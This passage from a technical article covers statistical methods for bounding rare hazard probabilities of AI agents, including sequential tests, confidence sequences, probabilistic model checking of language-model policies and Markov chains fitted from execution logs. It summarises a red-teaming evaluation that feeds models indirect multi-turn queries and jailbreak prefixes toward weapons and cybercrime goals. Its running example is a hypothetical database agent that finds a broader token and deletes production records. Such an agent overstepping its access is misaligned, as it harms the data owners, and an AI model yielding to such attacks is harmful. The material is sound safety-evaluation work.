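| Estimate $p$ to within 20%, Hoeffding | 461,000 | 46 million | 4.6 billion |
| Estimate $p$ to within 20%, about $100/p$ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Show the probability is below $p$, no hazard seen | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

After the runs, the analyst computes a 95% confidence interval for $p$ from the number of hazards, $k$. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the value of $p$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer hazards is 2.5%, and its lower end is the value at which the probability of $k$ or more is 2.5%. For one hazard in 50 runs, the interval runs from 0.0005 to 0.106. Intervals computed this way contain the true $p$ at least 95% of the time, whatever $p$ is, and usually a little more often.

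A common way to estimate a probability fails when no run has produced a hazard. PRISM uses this method by default, computing the half-width of the interval as $q\sqrt{v/n}$, where $v$ is the variance estimated from the sample, $n$ is the number of runs, and $q$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If no hazard has occurred, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval contains only zero regardless of the number of runs.

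### What a clean record is worth

If the hazard has probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The analyst can rule out every $p$ for which this chance is below 5%, so the upper bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$ (the rule of three). Getting the bound below 0.0001 takes 29,956 clean runs. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run with a frontier model at \$5 to \$15, so these runs would cost about \$150,000 to \$450,000.

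A single hazard in the 29,956 runs fails the test. To give the same bound of 0.0001, a plan that allows one hazard needs about 47,400 runs, and a plan that allows two needs about 63,000. The zero-hazard test also often fails agents that meet the requirement. An agent with a true probability of 0.00005, half the bound, would complete all 29,956 runs without a hazard only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a true probability of about one in 580,000.

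The bound is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the agent is safe. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) more usefully asks how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a model's rate of harmful replies is either 1% or 0.5%, and both are equally likely beforehand. After 520 clean prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%. In that case, a single harmful reply among the 520 would be stronger evidence than the clean record. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are large enough for common harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare ones.

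### Wald's sequential test

If the analyst only needs to know whether the hazard's probability is below a chosen limit, most of these runs may be unnecessary. With Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, the analyst checks the results after each run and stops once there is enough evidence to decide. Younes and Simmons based their acceptance sampling on this test.

The analyst first names an acceptable probability, say 0.001, and an unacceptable one, say 0.01. After every run, the analyst computes how much likelier the results so far would be under 0.01 than under 0.001, and takes the logarithm. With $k$ hazards and $m$ clean runs, this is

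$$\Lambda = k\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + m\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 2.303\,k - 0.00905\,m$$

If both error rates are 5%, the limits are $\pm\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or $\pm 2.944$. Testing stops with the verdict "acceptable" when $\Lambda$ falls to $-2.944$ and "unacceptable" when it rises to $+2.944$.

If no hazard occurs, $\Lambda$ reaches the lower limit after 326 runs ($2.944/0.00905$, rounded up). Each hazard raises $\Lambda$ by 2.303, which takes about 254 more clean runs to offset. An agent with one hazard therefore needs 580 clean runs in total to pass, and an agent with two hazards in its first 185 runs fails.

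The smallest fixed-size test with the same error limits takes 628 runs and passes agents with up to two hazards. Wald's test takes roughly 400 runs on average if the true hazard probability is 0.001, and roughly 240 if it is 0.01. A test that allows no hazards takes only 299 runs, but it would fail 26% of agents whose true probability is the acceptable 0.001.

A pass is evidence against a probability of 0.01, but it does not establish that the probability is as low as 0.001. An agent whose true probability is 0.004 could get either verdict. Dividing both values by ten makes the test about ten times as long, and an agent then needs 3,270 clean runs to pass.

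Bhardwaj's AgentAssay applies Wald's test to agent workflows to detect whether a new version of an agent is worse. Bhardwaj reports that it cut the number of trials by 78% across five models and three kinds of task, a larger reduction than theory would suggest near the boundary. For a test of a 90% pass rate against 80%, Bhardwaj gives average lengths of 52 and 34 runs, but the formulas in the same report yield about 54 in both cases. A fixed-size test needs about 100. The trials were also short and cheap, with 7,605 of them costing \$227 and using 12.4 million tokens, or about 1,600 tokens each. The result is therefore encouraging for routine quality checks but provides little evidence about long runs with rare hazards.

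Comparing two versions adds another problem because the old version's pass rate is itself an estimate. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses Wald's test to decide when a stored shortcut is reliable enough to replace a series of an agent's steps. It proves that the test loses its error guarantee if the analyst treats an estimated reference rate as known. The problem appeared only in borderline cases where the reference rate came from few labelled runs. An absolute limit such as "at most 0.001" avoids it.

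### Looking at the results early

Wald's limits account for the analyst checking the results after every run. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee for fixed-size intervals covers only one check, after a number of runs chosen beforehand, and can fail if the results influence when the analyst stops.

*CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned control policies as black boxes, notes that 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. It also suggests extending the sampling when early results look promising. An analyst who does this with ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds and sees one failure in the first 45 episodes would continue to 77, where a policy with one failure in total can still be certified. This extension raises the chance of certifying a policy that really fails 5% of the time from 9.9%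 to 14.5%. A second extension, to 105 episodes with two failures allowed, raises it to 17.6%. An analyst willing to extend forever would almost surely certify the policy eventually.

AgentAssay's verdict of "inconclusive" can lead to the same mistake, because the natural response is to run some more and look again. An observed pass rate of 90% against a threshold of 85% is inconclusive at 50 and 100 runs, and passes at 200.

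A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval after every run. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true $p$, so the analyst can stop at any time for any reason. One way to build the sequence is to extend Wald's idea from two candidate probabilities to all of them. For each candidate $p$, the analyst divides the probability of the results under a fixed mixture of other values by their probability under $p$. If $p$ is the true value, this ratio has an expected value of 1 after every run and, by Ville's inequality, at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The interval consists of the values whose ratio has stayed below 20.

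How much the upper limit increases depends on the mixture. After 3,000 clean runs, a mixture spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives an upper limit of 0.0037, compared with 0.0010 for the fixed-size bound. Putting half the weight on a probability of exactly zero lowers the mixture's limit to 0.0012. That seems a modest increase over the fixed-size bound in exchange for being able to monitor the results during the experiment, and the other half of the mixture keeps the interval valid if a hazard does occur.

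Confidence sequences built on Hoeffding's bound are much worse for rare hazards. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers to a prompt and stops once the whole confidence interval for the error rate lies on one side of the permitted rate. This rule is sensible for the error rates that paper considers, which are a few percent or more. But with its interval, showing that a hazard's probability is below 0.001 would take about 3.4 million runs in which the hazard never occurs.

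*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies confidence sequences to programs that improve themselves. In each round, the program proposes several edited versions of itself, and a test on a fixed set of tasks determines whether an edited version replaces the current one. The method reads the scores in random order and stops when the decision is clear. In six recorded loops, in which a small Qwen model rewrote its own instructions, the method needed 19.4% of the scores on average and made no wrong decision. The guarantee applies to a finite table with one recorded score per program and task. A second execution of the same program might score differently, so the method cannot bound the probability of a hazard in future runs without a further argument.

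Auditors often choose each test based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives statistical tests that remain valid under this kind of search. These address whether an auditor can find failures, but because the search targets failures, it does not estimate how often they occur under a fixed distribution of tasks. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a sequential test within a single run to predict, from the steps so far, whether the agent's final answer will be wrong.

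### Testing the steps separately

Some hazards require several steps in a row. The database agent might have to encounter a credential error, find a broader token, use it to access production and then delete something. An analyst could start the agent just before each step and see whether it takes that step. Developers already test for dangerous capabilities this way.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) works out what can be concluded from such tests if the agent never takes the step being tested. In its example, each of four steps is tested ten times, always with a negative result. At 97.5% confidence, these results are compatible with a probability of up to about 0.088 for every step, and the product of the four is about 0.00006. Establishing the same bound with whole runs would take about 61,000 of them, so the forty short tests appear to save a great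 deal of work.

What can be concluded about repeated attempts depends on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record bounds the total risk below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, for example because it can go on using a token it has found, the bound holds for up to 10 attempts.

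Multiplying the bounds for the separate steps assumes something the tests do not check, that the agent is at least as likely to take a step from the prepared state as it would be in a real run, after any history that leads there. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hidden factor decides every step. For instance, if an agent settles on a reckless plan in some runs, and takes all four steps in those runs only, the probability of the hazard equals the probability of a reckless plan. Forty negative tests bound that at about 9%, some 1,500 times higher than the product of the four steps' bounds. Language models condition each action on everything they have written so far, including the plan, so this looks like a serious objection to using the method for agent workflows, though testing whole runs avoids the problem.

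### A statistical model checker with a language model inside

Few people have connected a standard statistical model checker to a language model. The clearest case is *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, the July 2026 study whose running times appeared earlier. It used MultiVeStA, a tool that controls an outside simulator through three operations: reset the simulation with a new random seed, advance it by one step, and evaluate a quantity in the current state. An agent workflow could offer the same operations. With an earlier version of the interface, modellers had to clean up old data structures themselves at each reset. The new version creates a fresh copy of the model for each simulation, which is a better way to keep runs independent.

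The simulation was Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which red and blue individuals on a grid move if too few of their neighbours share their colour. One individual on the 20-by-20 grid used a language model to classify its neighbours from short sentences such as "Sky is beautiful", and recorded each answer with a tool call. The two smallest Qwen3.5 models misclassified sentences or got stuck, so the researchers used a larger one. MultiVeStA then estimated the share of contented individuals at each of 60 steps. The share rose from about 0.65 to about 1.0 both with and without the language model, and statistical tests found no difference between the two.

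The study shows that the connection works, but it did not examine hazards. Its 20 simulations were enough because it measured an average over about 300 individuals, only one of which used the language model, with the model's randomness set to the minimum. Whether an agent deletes a database is a single yes-or-no result per run, so the full sample sizes given above are needed.

### Certifying conversations

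*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) comes closer to the question of hazards. Its method, C3LLM, bounds the probability that a model gives a catastrophic reply during a five-query conversation. The researchers took 68 harmful goals from an existing test set, 28 on chemical and biological weapons and 40 on cybercrime. For each goal, they had other language models write queries that approach it indirectly, and kept 100. They then linked queries with similar meanings to turn each set into a graph.

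A Markov process on this graph generates the user's side of the conversation. Its state consists of the current query and the set of queries already used, so no query occurs twice. The model under test stays a black box that answers with the whole conversation in view. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues used four distributions of queries:

- **Random with jailbreaks:** each query comes at random from the unused ones, and with probability 0.2 a text designed to defeat the model's safeguards precedes it.
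- **Path:** the queries follow links in the graph, so the conversation stays on one subject.
- **Path to target:** the same, but the last query must be close in meaning to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** after an answer, the process favours queries closer to the goal, and after a refusal, queries further from it.

GPT-4o judged the replies in 50 sampled conversations for every combination of goal and distribution, and 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals were computed from its judgments. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds of these intervals across the 40 cybercrime goals for four of the six models, all from 2025 or earlier.

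| Distribution | Nova Premier | Claude Sonnet 4 | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random with jailbreaks | 0.000–0.071 | 0.028–0.205 | 0.086–0.314 | 0.721–0.935 |
| Path | 0.001–0.106 | 0.123–0.371 | 0.229–0.508 | 0.472–0.753 |
| Path to target | 0.001–0.106 | 0.195–0.467 | 0.309–0.597 | 0.543–0.813 |
| Adaptive | 0.000–0.071 | 0.195–0.467 | 0.318–0.607 | 0.543–0.813 |

The choice of distribution matters a great deal, and its effect differs between models. Jailbreak texts made DeepSeek-R1 much worse, while Claude Sonnet 4 was most vulnerable to ordinary-looking conversations that approached the goal gradually. Longer conversations raised the bounds for Claude, Llama and DeepSeek in the one scenario where the researchers varied the length.

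Fifty samples are more than enough to conclude that DeepSeek-R1 is unsafe. A typical interval starts at 0.72, so only a very inaccurate judge could put that conclusion in doubt. Results for single scenarios are less certain, since each model has 272 intervals and up to 14 of them could be expected to miss the true value, but the overall conclusion does not depend on a few intervals.

The same 50 samples cannot show that a model is safe. Even with no catastrophic reply in 50 conversations, the interval is 0.000 to 0.071, which is what Nova Premier typically got under two of the distributions. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues chose 50 because the intervals narrowed little beyond that, which is reasonable for failure rates near one half. Lowering the upper end to 0.001 would take 3,688 conversations without a catastrophic reply for each combination of goal and distribution, or about a million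 for each model. These are five-query chats with no tools and no databases to restore, so a database agent would need far more resources per run.

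## Neural and language-model policies in a known environment

Most exact methods can't be applied to the database agent because nobody has specified how its environment behaves. In grid games, simplified driving problems and other standard tests, however, the environment is a finite MDP with every probability specified, and only the policy is learned. Researchers have checked neural networks in such environments for years and began checking language models the same way in 2025.

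### Sampling a model with a network inside

In *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020), Gros, Hermanns and colleagues use a neural network to choose the actions in an MDP. In each state, the software passes the state's variables to the network, which returns an action. The software then samples the next state from the MDP's probabilities for that action, and repeats these steps until the run ends. Because the network chooses every action, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and the sample-size rules from the last section apply. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works regardless of the network's size or training.

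A network can return an action that the current state doesn't allow. The researchers send such a run to a "stalled" state, where it counts as neither a success nor a crash. Language-model agents make the same kind of mistake when they write malformed tool calls, and an analyst has to decide how to count those runs too.

Their test problem was Racetrack, in which a car must cross a grid from a starting line to a goal without hitting a wall. The state is the car's position and velocity, and each of the nine actions changes the velocity by at most one unit in each direction. The road is slippery, so the change fails with probability 0.2. The researchers trained small networks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. They estimated the probability of a crash from every cell of the map, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

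On the smallest of three maps, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On the other two, it was above 0.5 over large parts of the track, although these were the networks with the best training scores. On one map, increasing training from 70,000 to 90,000 practice runs raised the average score slightly, but the chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped map, a network that always practised from the starting line happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive the upper half.

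With a written-out MDP, an exact model checker can also compute the best result that any policy could achieve, which nobody can do for the database agent. Comparing the network with this optimum separates its mistakes from the effect of random slips on the ice. When the researchers raised the slip probability to 0.5, the network matched the optimum only near the goal line. If each action is instead chosen at random, as PRISM does by default, the car reaches the goal with probability below 0.1 from almost everywhere.

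The method scaled well. As the MDP grew from millions of states to almost 150 million, the number of runs needed per starting cell hardly rose, and the time per cell grew roughly in proportion to the size of the map. Checking every cell still took a lot of computation, and the scaling study used 158,377 processing hours. Half-trained networks needed the most runs because their outcomes were the most mixed, whereas networks early in training nearly always crashed and well-trained networks nearly always reached the goal. However, the margin of 0.01 is too wide for measuring rare crashes, which takes as many runs in Racetrack as in any other environment.

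### Simulators without a written-out model

Most environments that AI researchers use are ordinary programs, with no list of states or probabilities. MoGym, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes as a toolbox that combines training with verification, can't check policies in these environments because it needs a formal model. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that doesn't need one. It works with any environment that follows Gymnasium, a standard Python interface whose two main operations are "reset", which starts a new run, and "step", which carries out an action. The user writes each property as a function of the finished run, and the tool picks a suitable statistical method.

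PyDSMC's default methods are a poor choice for hazards. In one benchmark, an agent must cross a room while avoiding three moving obstacles. After 1,000 runs, PyDSMC reported a collision probability of 0 with a confidence interval from 0 to 0. PRISM's default interval fails in the same way. The Clopper–Pearson interval for no collisions in 1,000 runs has an upper limit of 0.0037. PyDSMC offers this method as an option, but Gros and colleagues found that it needed about twice as many runs as the default.

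Measuring several properties was more informative than measuring the score alone. The agent in that room reached the goal in 49% of runs and had no collisions, yet its runs lasted 112 steps on average. The researchers concluded that it often stood still until time ran out. They also compared training scores with separate test runs and found that the network with the best training score could be far from the best available.

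An agent workflow could also provide these operations, as it could for MultiVeStA. The analyst would then be sampling the real agent and could use a convenient library of interval methods, but would have no optimum for comparison.

### Computing the probability exactly

If the MDP is small enough, an analyst can skip the sampling. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from the initial state and ask the network for its action probabilities. They add every state that those actions could lead to, and repeat until no new states appear. (Dennis Gross, whose work fills much of what follows, is not the Timo Gros of deep statistical model checking.) The probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

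$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\; T(s,a,s')$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that this action leads to $s'$. If the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a certain square with probability 0.2, this action contributes 0.06. Storm, a probabilistic model checker similar to PRISM, then computes the probability of the hazard.

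An older shortcut keeps only the network's likeliest action in each state. Gross and Spieker ran both versions on the same policies:

| Property | Likeliest action only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

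The last row suggests that testing a language model with its randomness turned off can miss a risk entirely. Crazy Climber's policy never collides if it always takes its most likely action, but is certain to collide if it sometimes takes the others. The property sets no limit on the number of steps, so a small risk at each step can add up to certainty. The gap would probably be smaller over fifty steps.

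Querying the policy and building the chain take almost all of the time. Without a policy, Storm built and checked the full Crazy Climber MDP in 0.4 seconds. A language model is far slower than these networks. At the segregation study's 7.3 seconds per call, one call for each of the 40,960 states would take about three and a half days.

The states also have to be discrete. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) handles continuous states by dividing the state space into cells and using a verification tool to find every action the network could take in each cell. The analysis then treats all of those actions as possible anywhere in the cell. This overestimates the hazard probability, which is safer than underestimating it. It isn't clear how to do the same for a language model, since no tool can list every action it might choose across a set of prompts.

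### A language model in the network's place

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, applied the exact method to language models. Their policy has three parts:

$$\pi(s) = O(f(I(s)))$$

$I$ turns the state into a prompt, $f$ is the language model, and $O$ extracts an action from the reply, with a default action for replies that contain no valid one. In the Frozen Lake task, the prompt describes a 4-by-4 grid of slippery ice, including the positions of the four holes and the agent, and the model is told to reply with a one-word direction. The agent moves in that direction with probability 0.33 and otherwise slips to one side. The software queries the model once for each state the policy can reach, then passes the finished chain to Storm. The policy is memoryless because each prompt describes only the current state.

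The experiments covered five small open models, run on an ordinary computer, and networks trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of each hazard.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | timed out |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
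| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On the ice, four of the models had a 0.96 to 0.98 probability of falling in, barely better than the 0.986 for an agent that picked directions at random.

Mistral's perfect score is no better, because its policy can never reach the goal. The policy reaches only four of the grid's squares, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven. The chain's ten transitions are consistent with a model that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge. An agent that does nothing useful can satisfy a property that only forbids a hazard, so it is worth also checking that the agent completes the task.

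The results in the taxi column aren't directly comparable because the language models were prompted only to reach the gas station, while the trained network also had to carry passengers.

Gross and colleagues' results are exact, as they say, but only for an artificial policy. Ollama, the software they used to run the models, didn't provide token probabilities, so they fixed the random seed to make the same prompt always produce the same reply. The chain therefore contains only one reply per state. With normal settings, a model might answer differently each time it returned to a square, and Crazy Climber shows how much that can matter. An analyst could ask each question a hundred times and use the frequencies as action probabilities, but this would take a hundred times as many queries, and the result would again be an estimate.

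Running time was already a problem for DeepSeek-R1, which generates long reasoning before each answer. It took 15,276 seconds to cover the 17 states of Frozen Lake, about 15 minutes per state, while Llama took 13 seconds in total.

### A language model that writes the policy

A year later, much stronger models solved the same kind of task by a different route. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro write the weights of a small neural network directly as numbers, without any training. This is possible because simple networks can express rules. If $\text{relu}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0, then for a whole number $x$ and a whole-number threshold $c$,

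$$\text{relu}(x-c+1) - \text{relu}(x-c)$$

equals 1 when $x \ge c$ and 0 otherwise. Two neurons can therefore test whether a taxi has at least 4 units of fuel, and a neuron in the next layer can combine several such tests. The language model reads the environment's code, decides on a policy and writes the weights. It can then correct them using a list of optimal actions, and after that Storm checks the network and returns the probability to the language model if it is too low.

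All 18 first-draft networks, across three environments, achieved the best possible probability. In Frozen Lake, the best possible probability of reaching the goal is 0.822, so even an optimal policy falls into a hole with probability 0.18, the same as the trained network in the table above. The poor 2025 results look like a limitation of small models rather than of language models in general.

Gross took six networks written for a taxi with two passenger jobs and checked them on three. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and two never completed it. Those two had also passed the original check with probability 1, because it ended at the second job and did not cover what the network would do afterwards. Any result for the database agent likewise applies only to the horizon and task mix that were checked.

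Another experiment added a safety rule that the taxi must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel before finishing both jobs. In one run, the first network obeyed the rule with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. Corrections from the list of optimal actions raised that share to 98.4%, but the probability of obeying the rule fell to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored that probability. Average accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a whole run. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) had made this point with Frozen Lake, where a policy can match an expert in every state but one and still perform badly if that one mistake leads into a hole.

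These networks are tiny, with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, yet in 40 of their 95 answers the language models wrote a network with the wrong shape. But the approach avoids the main difficulty of checking a language model, because the policy that runs is a small, fixed, memoryless network. The database agent could similarly write a short script for a checker to examine before anything executes. Younes and Musliner did something close to this with generated plans in 2002. This works only if the agent doesn't need to improvise during execution.

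### Checking the text token by token

One could also treat the text itself as the state, so that each new token is one step of a Markov chain. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, built such chains with a tool called LLMCHECKER. A model with 32,000 possible tokens can generate more than $10^{22}$ different five-token texts, so at each step the tool keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or there are $k$ of them. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state, where the analysis stops.

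In one experiment, Mistral 7B continued the phrase "The player won because" for five tokens, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 15$. The chain had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. The probability of a male-associated continuation was 0.0365.

That number is exact only for the pruned chain. Keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps may leave as little as $0.8^5$, or 33%, by the end, with the rest going to the terminal state, where nobody checked the text. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.0365 to about 0.71, and the range is wider if the cap of 15 tokens took effect before the threshold did. In a smaller test with Gemma 2B and two tokens, raising the cap from 9 to 32,000 increased the result from 0.004 to 0.005 and made the chain about 19 times as large.

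Pruning is especially likely to miss rare hazards, because an unlikely outcome often begins with an unlikely token. To keep the total probability lost below 0.001 over a run of 1,600 tokens, the tool could discard only about one part in 1.6 million at each step, and the number of texts to track would grow enormously.

Token probabilities are more useful for a single short decision. If the reply is just "up" or "left", they directly give the action probabilities that the exact method lacked for language models. If the model reasons first, the probability of "up" is a sum over every line of reasoning it might have written, and sampling looks like the only practical way to estimate that sum.

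### What changes with a tool-using agent

None of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues applies this kind of PCTL checking to the plans of language-model agents. The calculations would be the same for the database agent, but they require a model of the environment, a memoryless policy and a state made of a few variables, none of which is available for that agent.

An analyst can model parts of the environment, such as the permission system and the approval procedure, and leave the agent's choices open. The worst case over those choices gives an upper bound on the hazard probability, but the bound is often useless. When Gross and Spieker left the choices open in Avoidance and Crazy Climber, the worst-case collision probability was 1 in both.

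The alternative is to estimate a model from observed behaviour. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) did this for a wheeled robot with a learned controller because they had no formal model of its surroundings. They represented the robot's state at each moment by its distance from the nearest obstacle, in bands about a metre wide, and added a state for a crash. They counted the moves between states in sampled trajectories to estimate the transition probabilities of a small Markov chain. From this they computed the chance of finishing without a crash and the chance of recovering after coming dangerously close to an obstacle. They found that ordinary training didn't improve these properties.

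Dong and colleagues used 300 trajectories because the results had stopped changing by that point. This shows that they had enough data to estimate the chain, but not that the chain describes the robot accurately. For example, the chain uses the same state for a robot 1.5 metres from a wall whether it is driving towards the wall or away from it. The chain also gives each mission the same probability of ending at every step, which makes one step the most likely mission length. A later section discusses when such simplifications give the right answer.

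Memory is another problem for the exact method. Frozen Lake needs only 17 queries because the prompt gives only the current position. If the prompt also listed earlier positions, each move could triple the number of possible prompts, producing up to 59,049 after ten moves. The tool would have to query the model on each one, whereas a sampled run of ten moves still takes only ten calls.

A developer could instead remove the agent's memory. At each step, the database agent would receive a fixed form instead of the transcript, containing only the table's name, whether the engineer has approved the deletion, and the number of errors so far. The policy would then be memoryless over a small set of forms, and exact checking would be possible if the developer could also model how the form changes after each action. The agent would probably do its job less well, because it often needs the text of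 an error message to fix the problem. That loss may be acceptable for a narrow step such as deciding whether to delete a table.

The remaining obstacle is that a tool-using agent works from text, and the analyst has to decide which state that text represents. In the 2025 experiments, the software wrote the prompt from the state, so the prompt contained exactly the information in the state. With a tool-using agent, two error messages may both belong to the state "credential error" and still lead the agent to act differently. Gross and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when they replaced "player" in their opening phrase with near-synonyms. "Athlete" and "champ" led to male-associated text considerably more often than "contestant" and "jock" did, although an analyst would surely have put all four in the same state.

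## Building a finite Markov model from execution logs

A company that has used its database agent for months probably has thousands of traces. An analyst can turn them into a small Markov chain and compute the hazard probability without running the agent again. This takes five steps: record what happened, map each moment to an abstract state, count the moves between states, convert the counts to probabilities, and solve the chain.

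Besides the transcript, each log entry needs to include the tool call, its arguments and its result, along with any facts about the environment relevant to the hazard, such as which credentials the agent held. The analyst also has to decide what counts as a step. Wang and Wei log one state per action for a household robot, but one per control cycle (ten per second) for a self-driving car.

Here is a short run of the database agent under a crude abstraction:

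| Logged step | Abstract state |
|---|---|
| Lists the tables in staging | Work |
| Tries to delete the test accounts and gets a credential error | Error |
| Retries with the same password and gets the same error | Error |
| Gets a new password from the engineer and deletes the accounts | Work |
| Reports that the job is done | Finished |

This run adds one to each of four counts: Work to Error, Error to Error, Error to Work, and Work to Finished.

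### A chain worked by hand

Suppose the analyst has logs of 182 complete runs, all starting in Work, with these (invented) totals:

| From | to Work | to Error | to Finished | to Deleted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 630 | 90 | 180 | 0 | 900 |
| Error | 88 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 100 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the chain's transition probabilities. From Work, the agent stays in Work with probability 0.70, moves to Error with probability 0.10 and finishes with probability 0.20. From Error, it returns to Work with probability 0.88, stays in Error with probability 0.10 and deletes production records with probability 0.02.

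Write $w$ and $e$ for the probabilities of ever reaching Deleted from Work and from Error:

$$w = 0.70\,w + 0.10\,e, \qquad e = 0.88\,w + 0.10\,e + 0.02$$

The first equation gives $e = 3w$. Substituting this into the second gives $1.82\,w = 0.02$, so $w = 1/91$, or about 1.1%, and $e = 3/91$, or about 3.3%.

With more states, the same calculation is easier in matrix form. Let $Q$ hold the probabilities of moving among the states where the run continues, and let $r$ hold the probability of going straight to the hazard from each of them:

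$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.10 \\ 0.88 & 0.10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hazard probabilities $h$ satisfy $h = Qh + r$, so $h = (I-Q)^{-1} r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Here

$$(I-Q)^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.182}\begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.10 \\ 0.88 & 0.30 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 4.95 & 0.55 \\ 4.84 & 1.65 \end{pmatrix}$$

This inverse is called the fundamental matrix, and each of its entries is an expected number of visits. A run that starts in Work spends an average of 4.95 steps in Work and 0.55 in Error. Each step in Error has a 0.02 chance of leading to deletion, so the probability of deletion is $0.55 \times 0.02$, again about 1.1%. For a horizon of $d$ steps, the formula becomes $(I-Q^d)(I-Q)^{-1}r$, which gives about 0.9% for ten steps.

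The answer of 1/91 is also the fraction of logged runs that ended in a deletion, 2 out of 182. If every run starts in the same state and continues to its end, a chain fitted to the raw counts visits each state, on average, as often per run as the agent did in the logs. Its overall hazard probability therefore equals the observed fraction, however the analyst groups the steps before the end. Fitting a chain also doesn't make the estimate more precise. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 2 hazards in 182 runs is still 0.13% to 3.9%.

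A chain is useful for other questions, such as how likely a hazardous outcome is once the agent has met an error, or what would happen if errors were rarer. These answers do depend on the grouping, and a later section discusses when to trust them.

### Smoothing

A move that never occurred in the logs gets a probability of zero, although it may only be rare. The usual correction, Laplace smoothing, adds a small constant $\alpha$ to every count. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ the total number of moves out of $i$, and $k_i$ the number of states that can follow $i$, the estimate is

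$$\hat P(i \to j) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + k_i\,\alpha}$$

Wang and Wei set $\alpha$ to 1 and apply it only to moves that are possible in their domain. A crashed car, for instance, can't reach its destination, so that move keeps a probability of zero.

Smoothing barely changes the probabilities of common moves but can greatly change a hazard probability. With $\alpha = 1$ and all four moves allowed from both states, the hazard probability in the hand-worked chain rises from 1.1% to 2.1%. Much of the increase comes from the move from Work straight to Deleted, which never appears in the logs but now has a probability of 1 in 904 at every working step. An analyst who knows that the agent can't reach production without first meeting an error can rule that move out, which lowers the hazard probability to 1.6%.

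When the logs contain no hazard, the smoothing constant $\alpha$ determines the estimated hazard probability. Suppose the company has 180 complete runs without a deletion, in which 90 of the 100 moves out of Error led back to Work and 10 led to another error. Raw counts give a hazard probability of zero. If direct moves from Work to Deleted are ruled out, smoothing with $\alpha = 1$ gives 0.53%, and smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives 0.055%. The logs can't be used to choose between these figures, because 180 runs without a deletion are compatible with any probability up to about 1.7%. Smoothing sensibly keeps a monitor from treating unseen moves as impossible, but it adds no information about how likely a rare hazard is.

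### States from expert predicates

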